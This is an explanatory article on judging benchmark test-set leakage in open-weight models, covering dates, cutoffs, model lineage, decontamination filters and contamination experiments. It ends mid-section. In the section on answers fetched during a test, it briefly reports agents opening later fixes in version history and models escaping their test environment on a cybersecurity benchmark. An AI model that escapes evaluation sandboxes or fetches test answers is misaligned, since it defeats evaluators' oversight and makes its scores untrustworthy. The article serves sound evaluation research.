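# Benchmark Scores of Open-Weight Models Released After the Benchmark: Judging Test-Set Leakage When Training Data Cannot Be Checked

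## What test-set leakage is, and why a model's release date matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure an AI model's ability in an area such as grade-school arithmetic, programming or graduate-level science. Test-set leakage, which much of the literature calls contamination, is the presence of those questions, their answers or close equivalents in the model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. A school could investigate who had the key, but outsiders cannot inspect a model's training data when its developer keeps it private.

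The problem is common with open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, or parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), but usually not their training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) points out that people increasingly choose among these models by benchmark score. Many of the benchmarks are older than the models, and if a test was public while the developer was still collecting data, some of the model's score may come from having trained on the test.

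A score is interesting only as an estimate. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school word problems, and nobody needs a machine to answer those particular problems again. What people want to know is how often the model would be right on new problems of the same sort. Write $A$ for the share of test items the model would get right if it had never met any of them, $q$ for the share it did meet in training, and $g$ for the average gain in accuracy on those. The expected score is then

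$$S = A + qg$$

and $qg$ is the inflation, the part of the score due to leakage and not to ability. A longer test does not help, since more questions shrink the random error around $A + qg$ and leave $qg$ where it was. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, make the same point when they call such a score a biased estimate of how well the model generalises.

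Many things besides leakage can change a score. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that their model Soofi S first scored 9.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, then 79.4% with the same weights after they stopped the test software from cutting long answers short. A surprising score is therefore a reason to check the test set-up before suspecting the training data.

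### How a model is trained, and what its weights reveal

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Soofi S, whose developers published its training recipe, was pretrained on about 27 trillion tokens. For the first 20 trillion, roughly half the mixture was English web text, and most of the rest was code, worked reasoning, academic writing, German and mathematics. Then came about 6.6 trillion tokens of more selective material and a short stretch of very long documents. Some of the pretraining data consisted of instructions with example answers, 3.5% of the mixture at first and 8.5% later, so a model has already been trained on a good deal of exam-like text by the end of pretraining.

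Post-training follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Test items can enter the training data at any of these stages. The training cutoff, the date after which a developer says it collected no data, often covers only pretraining, so post-training data may include test items published after that date.

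An evaluator who has downloaded a model's weights can do several things that a paid online service rarely allows in full. The evaluator can read the probability the model gives to each token of a test question, or fine-tune a copy on chosen material and see what changes. The downloaded weights also stay the same, so a colleague can repeat the test on the same model a year later.

None of this yields a list of training documents. Training adjusts a model's parameters, and no known procedure can reconstruct the corpus from them. Models can reproduce fragments of it, though. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents base models (models that have only been pretrained) writing out complete test questions, with answers, that appeared nowhere in the prompt. But a model may also have been trained on items it does not reproduce.

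When a model's training data is public as well as its weights, as with Olmo, anyone can search the data for a test question. But *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most frontier developers do not publish their training data even when they publish weights. Droste and colleagues describe the typical open release as weights plus little more than a total token count.

### The date argument

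If all of a model's training ended before a test item was written, the item cannot have been in the training data, and no leakage detector is needed to show this. The argument is strongest when the model was also released before the item was written, because the evaluator then has a dated, downloadable file and doesn't have to take the developer's word for when training ended. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions as they take place, uses this argument to treat models released before a competition's date as guaranteed uncontaminated.

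The guarantee covers the item as written, but parts of it may have appeared earlier, because competition setters reuse ideas and sometimes more of an old problem. *MathArena* searched for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found that eight from the AIME, an American high-school competition, and one from the HMMT, a student tournament, were already online in similar form.

A model may also have trained on the source material behind a benchmark's questions, even if it never saw the questions themselves. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose questions come from published case reports. The questions may never have been published, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls, and a model can answer by recalling them. Zhang and colleagues similarly generated 1,643 new questions from mathematics and physics papers with known publication dates.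 A question written after a model's release can still depend on a theorem that was already known before it.

If training ended before a test item became public, the date can rule out leakage of that item. If training ended afterwards, the developer could have collected the item, but the date doesn't prove that it did. Nor can readers tell from the release itself, because the weights, licence and table of scores on a download page would look the same either way.

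A model's release date is also only a proxy for the date its training ended. Soofi S finished pretraining on 13 May 2026. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the release followed in July, with the fine-tuned versions still in beta testing. A benchmark written in June would predate the base model's release but be absent from its training data, while the fine-tuned versions could have been trained on it. An evaluator who uses the gap between the end of training and the release depends on the developer's account of when each stage ended.

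A benchmark's relevant date is usually the day its questions first became public. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about company annual reports. Its creator kept both the questions and the source reports off the public web until publication, which the paper says gives "reasonable confidence" that the models it compares did not train on them. It also warns that a benchmark no model has seen when it is created may be partly contaminated a few months later.

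### Routes into the training data

Suppose a university group publishes 500 problems in January, with the answers in the same file. One problem reads, "A tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 15 litres a minute while a hose adds 3. After how many minutes is the tank empty?" The answer is 20.

Web crawls are the obvious way for test questions to enter training data. A crawler may fetch the group's own page, but it is more likely to collect a copy. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly new benchmarks spread across repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. By March a student has pasted the tank problem into a forum and somebody has replied "net loss is 12 a minute, so 20". The thread is on another site and doesn't name the benchmark, so a developer who blocks the group's website still collects it.

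Code repositories also hold copies, since people who test models tend to keep the test questions next to the test scripts. Model developers value repository text for pretraining and generate more text from it. The code data for Soofi S included machine-generated question-and-answer pairs about real code, rewritten programs, step-by-step dialogues and translations from one programming language into another. A data file containing the tank problem could therefore yield several texts that no longer look like a benchmark.

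Test questions can also leak through fine-tuning sets compiled from other datasets. Someone may gather word problems from a dozen places, drop the columns that record where each came from, and upload the result as practice material. In the case of Soofi S, the developers included a collection called QA-base, which was meant to hold reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. One source was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with no practice portion. Its publishers distribute the whole test as a single section labeled "train", the hosting site's default. The software that assembled QA-base selected questions by label, so it included the test.

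In that case, the training data contained paraphrases and German machine translations of GPQA rather than its original wording. Either can leak a test set. Developers use language models to reword good text at scale because good text is scarce, and a model might reword the tank problem as "A cistern with 240 L in it loses 15 L and gains 3 L every minute; when does it run dry?" This is a semantic duplicate, a differently worded example that is close enough to the original that learning to solve it is enough to solve both. A search for the original string will miss it. Spiesberger and colleagues found material in Olmo 3's public training data that works like samples from major reasoning benchmarks.

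Translation hides a test item's wording even more thoroughly but does not remove the benefit of having seen the item. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on Arabic versions of test items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. All four then scored higher on the English original. The researchers call this deliberate fine-tuning a proxy for accidental leakage in pretraining, but the result shows that knowledge of an item can carry over from one language to another.

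A developer can also get the tank problem from another model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a stronger model a large batch of problems and keeps its worked solutions. If the batch contains a copy of the tank problem, or if the stronger model reproduces the problem when asked to invent exercises, it enters the training data with a clean explanation and no trace of the university group. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* lists distillation among the ways that even gated benchmarks, which are available only on request, may end up in training.

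Reinforcement-learning task sets work differently, because the model need not see the answer as text. The developer supplies the tank problem and a checker that accepts 20, and training rewards whatever reasoning ends in 20. For agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), the checker is often a hidden program that inspects the finished work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example that points to leakage of such programs. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent open-weight model, named the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, none of which the task mentions. The paper interprets this as a sign of exposure in post-training, but the behaviour alone cannot show at which stage or by which route the content reached the model.

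A school textbook full of tank-and-pump problems with different numbers teaches the method, which a mathematics test is supposed to reward, so training on it is not leakage. Definitions of contamination often cover more than the test items themselves. Angulo and colleagues class the forum thread, the paraphrase and the German translation as direct contamination, because withholding the benchmark would have prevented them. They also describe distributional contamination, in which the test items are new but their pattern is so familiar from training that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Chai and colleagues include training data from the same distribution as the test, such as another random portion of the same benchmark. By either definition, a model can count as contaminated without having seen a single test item. A textbook problem may also happen to match a test item almost exactly.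 Withholding the benchmark would not have kept that problem out of the training data, but training on it gives away the answer just as a leaked item would. When interpreting a score, it therefore makes sense to count close equivalents as leakage whatever their origin.

### Exposure, inflation and intent

People arguing about a suspicious score often treat three claims as one: that the model trained on test items, that this raised its score, and that the developer intended it to. Each claim needs different evidence. A model can train on test items without scoring higher, and if its score does rise, the developer may not have intended it.

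Exposure means that a given item was in the training data. It does not guarantee an inflated score. The model may have been able to solve the tank problem anyway, or it may have seen the problem once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing. Abbas and colleagues also ran their experiment on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question. Exposure had mixed effects there, and one of the four models did far worse after training on the full translated test than after training on none of it. In other settings, even a single copy of a test set in pretraining has a measurable effect, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*.

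Properly measuring how much leakage inflates a model's score requires a version of the same model that was not exposed to the leaked material. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) made this comparison using 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended on an arbitrary private fact that no amount of skill could work out. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on every task. The exposed version did better on average in every setting. A model downloaded from the internet has no unexposed version to compare it with, so proof that an item was in its training data does not show how much the exposure raised its score.

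The Soofi S accident shows how the three claims differ. Exposure is certain, because the developers found the leaked items in their own files. The leak probably inflated scores, but nobody knows by how much. During the phase of training that included the leaked items, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, climbed from 32.3 to 43.4 with no sudden jump, while the score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 18.3 points. Before the discovery, the consortium had credited its data recipe with a 9.6-point advantage on GPQA-Diamond over a model of identical design, The Decoder reports. Afterwards, it withdrew all its GPQA results rather than try to correct them.

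The explanation that the leak was accidental, caused by a mislabelled file, is believable, especially because the team had published the dataset in which outsiders found the test items. If the consortium had released only the weights, outsiders could not have inspected the data, and the score might well have gone unchallenged.

Developers can also aim at a benchmark without training on its items, for example by generating similar exercises or tuning to the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reserves the word "benchmaxxing" for this practice. It may make a score a poor guide to ability, but it is not leakage. An evaluator interpreting a score needs to know whether it is inflated and can usually ignore the developer's motives.

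### Answers fetched during the test

A model with a search tool might look up the tank problem, find the university group's page and copy the answer, 20. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination and distinguish it from leakage in training. It can also happen offline, when the test environment contains the answer. Programming tests built from real projects have sometimes left the later fix in the project's version history, where an agent could open it.

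A model that finished training years before the test was written can still find the answers online while taking it, so its training date doesn't rule out this kind of leakage. Because the fault affects a single run of the test and not the model's weights, the remedies are also different. Evaluators can cut off the network, clean the environment, and read the record of what the model did. A capable agent may still get around isolation. In July 2026, models being evaluated on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment. But an evaluator can rule out this fault by running an open-weight model on a local machine with no tools or file access.

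## Checking dates, model lineage and the developer's statements

The first check needs no access to the model. An evaluator collects dates and documents to work out whether the test items could have reached the training data. If they could not have, which is the case for only a few pairs of model and test, the evaluator can stop there. Otherwise, the same documents help show at which stage, and through whose data, the items might have leaked.

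### Building the timeline

The timeline needs four kinds of date: when the test items first became public, when the material behind them did, when the developer stopped collecting data for each stage of training, and when the exact weights under test came out. Write $t$ for the day an item became public, and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ for the days on which collection ended for each body of data behind the model. These include the data behind its base model and any outputs of other models that it trained on. By the date argument, exposure to the item is impossible when

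$$t > \max(c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

Outsiders rarely know all the dates on the right, but every $c_i$ falls before the release date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the release date as the strict upper limit on a model's knowledge and the declared cutoff as a guideline.

Either date is easy to get wrong. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which builds tasks for AI agents from biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, online or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints.

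The most common mistake in dating models is to give a revision the release date of the original whose name it keeps. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists December 2024 as the release date of DeepSeek-V3-0324, but that is when the original V3 came out. The suffix refers to the revision's date, 24 March 2025. Anyone who relied on the earlier date would wrongly conclude that the revised model could not have trained on a test published in February 2025.

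### What a declared cutoff leaves out

When benchmark items are older than a model's release, evaluators tend to rely on the model's declared training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish this date to tell users where the model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. The date may also cover only pretraining.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, NVIDIA dates the pretraining and post-training data separately. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, the pretraining data runs to September 2025 and the post-training data to May 2026. NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives 30 September 2025 as the last day of the newest GitHub code and lists the post-training datasets that the company released. A programming test published in January 2026 could be in the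 post-training data, but an evaluator who knew only the pretraining date would wrongly conclude that the model could not have seen it.

*ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about promoting films and other entertainment, relies on declared cutoffs. Its test items date from January 2026 onwards, and the latest cutoff among the models it compares is December 2025. It concludes that none of them "could have memorized the evaluation content". For the two Gemma 4 models, however, the date it cites is explicitly a pretraining cutoff. The conclusion may be true, but establishing it would require post-training dates or release dates.

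It can be unclear whether a developer has declared a cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* found none for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the documents it examined. In the same month, *BioStudyBench* listed developer-published cutoffs for three models from these companies: January 2026 for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, December 2025 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two papers may have used different documents or covered different models. An evaluator should keep a copy of the document that gives the date, with its exact wording.

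### Measured cutoffs

Researchers have also tried to measure when a model's knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find dates at which its scores dropped abruptly. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy to a curve with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau.

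The measured cutoff is often earlier than the declared one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a declared cutoff in mid-2024, but Pęzik and colleagues found a single drop in September 2023. When they asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021.

The result also depends on the questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has a declared cutoff of December 2023, the same researchers found drops in February and September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of knowledge cutoffs for financial backtesting, found that the model's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, more than two years before the later of those drops.

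Part of the gap between declared and measured dates comes from the age of the text that developers collect. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicted best. The training data of RedPajama, an open-data model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions from around mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the deduplication software had missed near-identical copies.

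A measured cutoff cannot rule out test-set leakage. It is the approximate date after which a model's recall of widely reported facts fades, and a file of 500 test problems in the fine-tuning data would hardly change it. If a model reliably answers questions about events after its declared cutoff, its developer must have used later data, but failure to answer them doesn't show that no later data was used.

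Even evidence that a model knows about events after its declared cutoff can be hard to interpret. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was in November. It then gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers don't count this as confirmed knowledge of the meeting, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

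### Tracing where a model came from

A developer can vouch only for its own part of a model's training, and many open-weight models start from another company's weights. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model in unusual detail. The team at Amazon started with an unchanged copy of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They then put it through eight stages of post-training, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on 9.01 million examples.

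The examples came from 17 public datasets. The Amazon team generated no answers itself, but several of the datasets contained answers generated by other models, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. Rufus-Air was therefore trained on output from all of these models, although the team did not set out to distil any of them.

The other models' answers are in public files that anyone can search for test items. The base model is harder to check because Z.ai has not disclosed its training data, and Pęzik and colleagues found no declared cutoff for GLM-4.5, the larger model in the same family. Amazon screened its own fine-tuning data, but that cannot show whether Z.ai had already trained on the test.

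Dates can narrow down where a leak could have happened. Pęzik and colleagues give August 2025 as the release date of the base model, GLM-4.5. The 2024 problems of the AIME, an American high-school math competition, were published before then, so they could have entered either the base model's data or Amazon's. The 2026 problems were published afterward, so they could have leaked only through Amazon's post-training. Chang and colleagues found a fine-tuning example that matched a 2026 problem, along with dozens of matches to the 2024 problems, and removed them all.

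Leakage in a base model can also affect every model built on it. INTELLECT-3, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Rufus-Air share a base model, and in Amazon's tests they scored 72.4, 73.9 and 75.6 respectively on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. If the base model's training data included GPQA questions, all three scores may be too high, though the differences between them would probably be affected less. Reused datasets also spread leaks, as with the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data.

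### How a word-overlap filter works

Developers who report that they decontaminated their data usually mean that they searched it for strings of text shared with the test. The common method uses n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words. The tank problem from the previous section can serve as an example: "A tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 15 litres a minute while a hose adds 3. After how many minutes is the tank empty?"

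Suppose the filter looks for eight-word phrases. With capitals and punctuation removed, the problem is 25 words long and contains 18 overlapping phrases of that length, starting with "a tank holds 240 litres a pump removes" and "tank holds 240 litres a pump removes 15". The filter counts how many of these phrases appear in each training example. Chang and colleagues sample about 20 evenly spaced phrases per test item, which for a problem this short means using all of them. They drop a training example if it contains at least half of the phrases from any one item.

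A verbatim copy contains all 18 phrases, so it is removed. A forum post that quotes only the first two sentences contains ten, or 56%, and is also removed. If an American website copies the whole problem but spells "litres" as "liters", each changed word alters every phrase that includes it. Only eight phrases, or 44%, still match, so the copy stays in the training data.

The reworded version from the previous section, about a cistern that loses 15 L and gains 3 L every minute, shares no two consecutive words with the original. No phrase length or threshold would catch it without also removing a vast amount of unrelated text. A translation, like the Arabic ones that Abbas and colleagues used, is just as hard to catch.

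OpenAI used different rules for its earlier models. GPT-3's filter looked for a shared run of 13 words, and GPT-4's for a shared run of 50 characters. With either rule, one match is enough. Applied to every possible run in the tank problem, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | First two sentences quoted | Full copy with "liters" | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: a shared run of 13 words | Caught | Caught | Missed |
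| GPT-4: a shared run of 50 characters | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Rufus-Air: at least half of an item's 8-word phrases | Caught | Missed | Missed |

A strict filter also flags harmless text. When Chang and colleagues screened training data for overlap with SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, 11,874 examples matched. They traced the matches to generic code for running tests in a single benchmark task and kept the examples.

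Their screening against ten benchmarks removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from one synthetic dataset. They considered mathematics tests and GPQA especially prone to leakage, so they ran two more searches for those. The first looked for eight-word phrases shared by test items and training examples, and found 26 contaminated pairs. The second compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They checked the closest matches by hand and confirmed 42 pairs that the phrase search had missed. Including borderline cases, they removed 4,187 examples in all, less than 0.05% of the fine-tuning data.

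This account is more thorough than most developers give, but an evaluator still has to check whether it covers the benchmark in question. The team does not name LiveCodeBench or BrowseComp when describing this screening, although it reports results on both. Chang and colleagues also accept that filters of this kind "cannot rule out all leakage".

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

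Measuring how much gets past such filters requires searching the training data by meaning, which Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's published data. Their search covered a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, around 260 gigabytes of text in total. They looked for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (long murder mysteries to solve).

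The researchers computed embeddings for each test item and each piece of training text. For every MBPP and CodeForces item, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of matches in each of five datasets. A language model then classified each candidate as a semantic duplicate or not, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged. To test the first model, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. It identified at least 96% of the equivalent or near-verbatim pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others. But it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, so the study probably undercounted duplicates.

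Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the pairs they had confirmed. The most effective filter, the 50-character rule, removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data these pairs came from, so the same filters would probably remove a larger share of the duplicates in raw data.

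Other developers' filters are unlikely to do much better. The researchers compared what developers disclosed about decontamination for nine model releases, and every method the developers named works on the wording of the text. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions filtering by meaning, and it gives no details.

The 100% figure for MBPP is not evidence that anyone copied the benchmark, because a semantic duplicate need not resemble the test item. One MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in another programming language that does the same. Another is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is the classic exercise of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. In 43% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers classified, the problem statements differ and only the underlying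 algorithm is the same. Exercises this elementary would be common on the web even if MBPP had never existed. The duplicates may still make the score a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

Leakage was plainer with ZebraLogic. At least 49.5% of its test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think direct training on the test is the likely reason. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the preceding stage, where they found no duplicates, so further training might have raised it again even without the duplicates.

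#### What the duplicates did to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues also split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or rewritten. On MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points on the half they came from and only 2.4 on the other, while rewritten solutions added 8.7 and 7.2. On ZebraLogic, rewritten puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on text that merely resembled the test items brought no comparable gain on any of the three benchmarks, so exposure to similar topics does not explain the improvement.

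A second experiment used a more realistic amount of leakage. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. They trained three small open-weight models on this set for ten passes, and trained a second copy of each on the 10,000 clean examples. On the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training set, the contaminated copies scored higher than the clean copies by 11.4 points for Olmo-3-7B, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

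This changes the formula in the previous section, $S = A + qg$, which assumed that leakage helps only on items the model has met. If the remaining items gain $h$ points on average, the expected score is

$$S = A + qg + (1-q)h$$

For Qwen3-8B, half of the items had duplicates ($q = 0.5$). Scores rose by 13.2 points on those items and 9.9 points on the rest. The exposed items account for only 6.6 points of the total gain of about 11.6. If an evaluator deleted every exposed item from the test, the model would still score 9.9 points above the clean model on the remaining items.

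Whether all of that is inflation depends on whether the model learned something useful beyond MuSR. The researchers think it mostly did not, because scores on related benchmarks generally stayed flat, but their comparison tests were weak. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For MBPP, however, rewritten solutions raised the score on the comparison test, the HumanEval programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real progress in programming.

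The "realistic" rate is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers took it from MBPP and applied it to MuSR, for which they found no duplicates in the Olmo data. Each item had only four copies, but the copies of all 125 items made up 5% of the fine-tuning set, and the models went through that set ten times. For Olmo-3-7B, the gap on unexposed items appeared only late in training, partly because the clean copy of the model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The results for the two Qwen models are firmer because the gap was already there after five passes. The experiments show that reworded test items can raise a score by about ten points under some conditions, but they don't provide a correction to subtract from other models' scores. The next section covers experiments that address the amount of leakage more directly by varying the number of copies in pretraining.

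### Searching public corpora in place of the undisclosed one

When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, public web data can partly substitute for it. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive that regularly publishes new copies of a large part of the web. If a test item is in a Common Crawl release from before the model's training ended, the developer could easily have collected it.

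Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* runs this search for 24 benchmarks, looking for exact matches in two public training corpora and six Common Crawl releases from 2025. Some of its results are below, given as the percentage of each benchmark's entries it classes as contaminated.

| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline (training corpus) | Lowest of the six crawls | Highest of the six crawls |
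|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 28.4 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The GSM8K results show why failing to find a benchmark in one crawl proves little. Infini-gram mini found 0.7% of the benchmark in the 2025-18 crawl and 74.2% in 2025-21, the next crawl on its list. An evaluator who searched only the earlier crawl would have concluded that the test was almost absent from the web. Developers usually combine several crawls, and each new one can pick up a benchmark that has been online for years.

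A search for exact matches also misses everything the word-overlap filters miss. LiveCodeBench's zeros mean that no problem turned up in its original wording, and the Olmo 3 study suggests that reworded versions of programming problems are common. Common Crawl also does not include licensed material, exercises that a developer generated itself, or private reinforcement-learning tasks.

A positive result shows that an item was available, but the developer may have skipped that crawl or filtered the item out. If the search matches only the question, the answer may not have been on the page.

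A search of a model's training data can miss leakage if it checks only for duplicate rows. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the published training data of Tabula-8B, a language model that predicts values in tables. Its developers had acknowledged that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in that data, but had expected little effect. Gorla and Puduppully looked for names and identifiers that pointed to particular records, and for rows with the same values under different column names. They also looked for task-level leakage, meaning facts that would solve a task without the original record, such as the day of the week on which a date fell. One evaluation dataset, about women in the American labour force, overlapped completely with the training data, and Tabula-8B had scored 99.6% on it. They also found task-level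 leakage involving weekdays, which standard methods for removing duplicate rows do not catch.

### A checklist for exposure

An evaluator can work through these checks in order and stop as soon as one settles the matter.

1. Find the earliest date on which each test item, or any earlier version of it, became public. Note separately when its source material did.
2. Find the release date of the exact weights under test, including any revision. If every item is younger than the weights, exposure to the items as written is impossible.
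3. Otherwise, list the base model, the models whose outputs went into the training data, and the reused datasets. Give each a date, and mark the ones whose contents are undisclosed.
4. Find the declared cutoff and check which stages of training it covers. Treat any stage without a date as running up to the release.
5. Read the developer's account of its filtering. Note which benchmarks it covers, which stages, and whether it could detect a reworded copy.
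6. Search whatever training data is public, then look for the test in public web corpora.

For each combination of model and test, exposure to the test items is classed as impossible, documented or possible. It is impossible if the dates exclude it, and documented if someone has found the items, or close equivalents, in data that the model trained on. In every other case it is possible, even if the developer filtered the training data or a search of public data found nothing. The table applies these categories to four cases.

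| Model and test | Evidence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base on AIME 2026 | The weights came out in 2025, before the competition | Impossible |
| Rufus-Air on AIME 2026 | The team removed one matching example, but its filters could have missed others | Possible |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra on a programming test from January 2026 | The post-training data runs to May 2026 | Possible, unless a search of the released post-training data finds the test |
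| The original Olmo 3 Instruct on ZebraLogic | At least 49.5% of the test was in the reinforcement-learning data | Documented |

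## How much leakage raises a score

When dates and documents can't rule out exposure, an evaluator needs to know how much it could have raised the score. In the formula $S = A + qg + (1-q)h$, the unknowns are the share of exposed items, $q$, the average gain on those items, $g$, and any gain on the rest, $h$. Researchers estimate the gains by deliberately adding test items to a model's training data, then comparing its score on those items with its score on clean questions or with the score of a copy trained without them. The gain on the added items has ranged from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

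Part of that range comes from how hard the leaked questions are. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. The score hardly changed when the leaked questions were easy, but leaking hard ones turned wrong answers into right ones. Dropping those hard questions did not correct the score, because the remaining ones were easier than the full test. The researchers propose that developers plant some test questions in the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate a correction, which an outsider can't do with a finished model.

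Leakage can add at most 5 points to the score of a model that would get 95% without it, but up to 70 points if the model would get 30%. How much of that possible increase occurs depends mainly on how many copies of each test item the model trained on, and how much other text it trained on alongside and after them.

### Copies, model size and forgetting

Later work builds on experiments by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data. They included some questions 4 times, some 12 times and some as many as 144 times, and held out 10,000 others as a control. In the runs below, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends for a given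 computing budget. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model size | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and more than 15 for the largest. In preliminary runs with single copies, the differences were often only one or two points, within the margin of error.

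Developers now train most models on far more than the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter, and the extra text weakens the effect of leaked questions on the score. When Bordt and colleagues put 12 copies of each question in the training data, a 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount. At fifteen times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect a gain.

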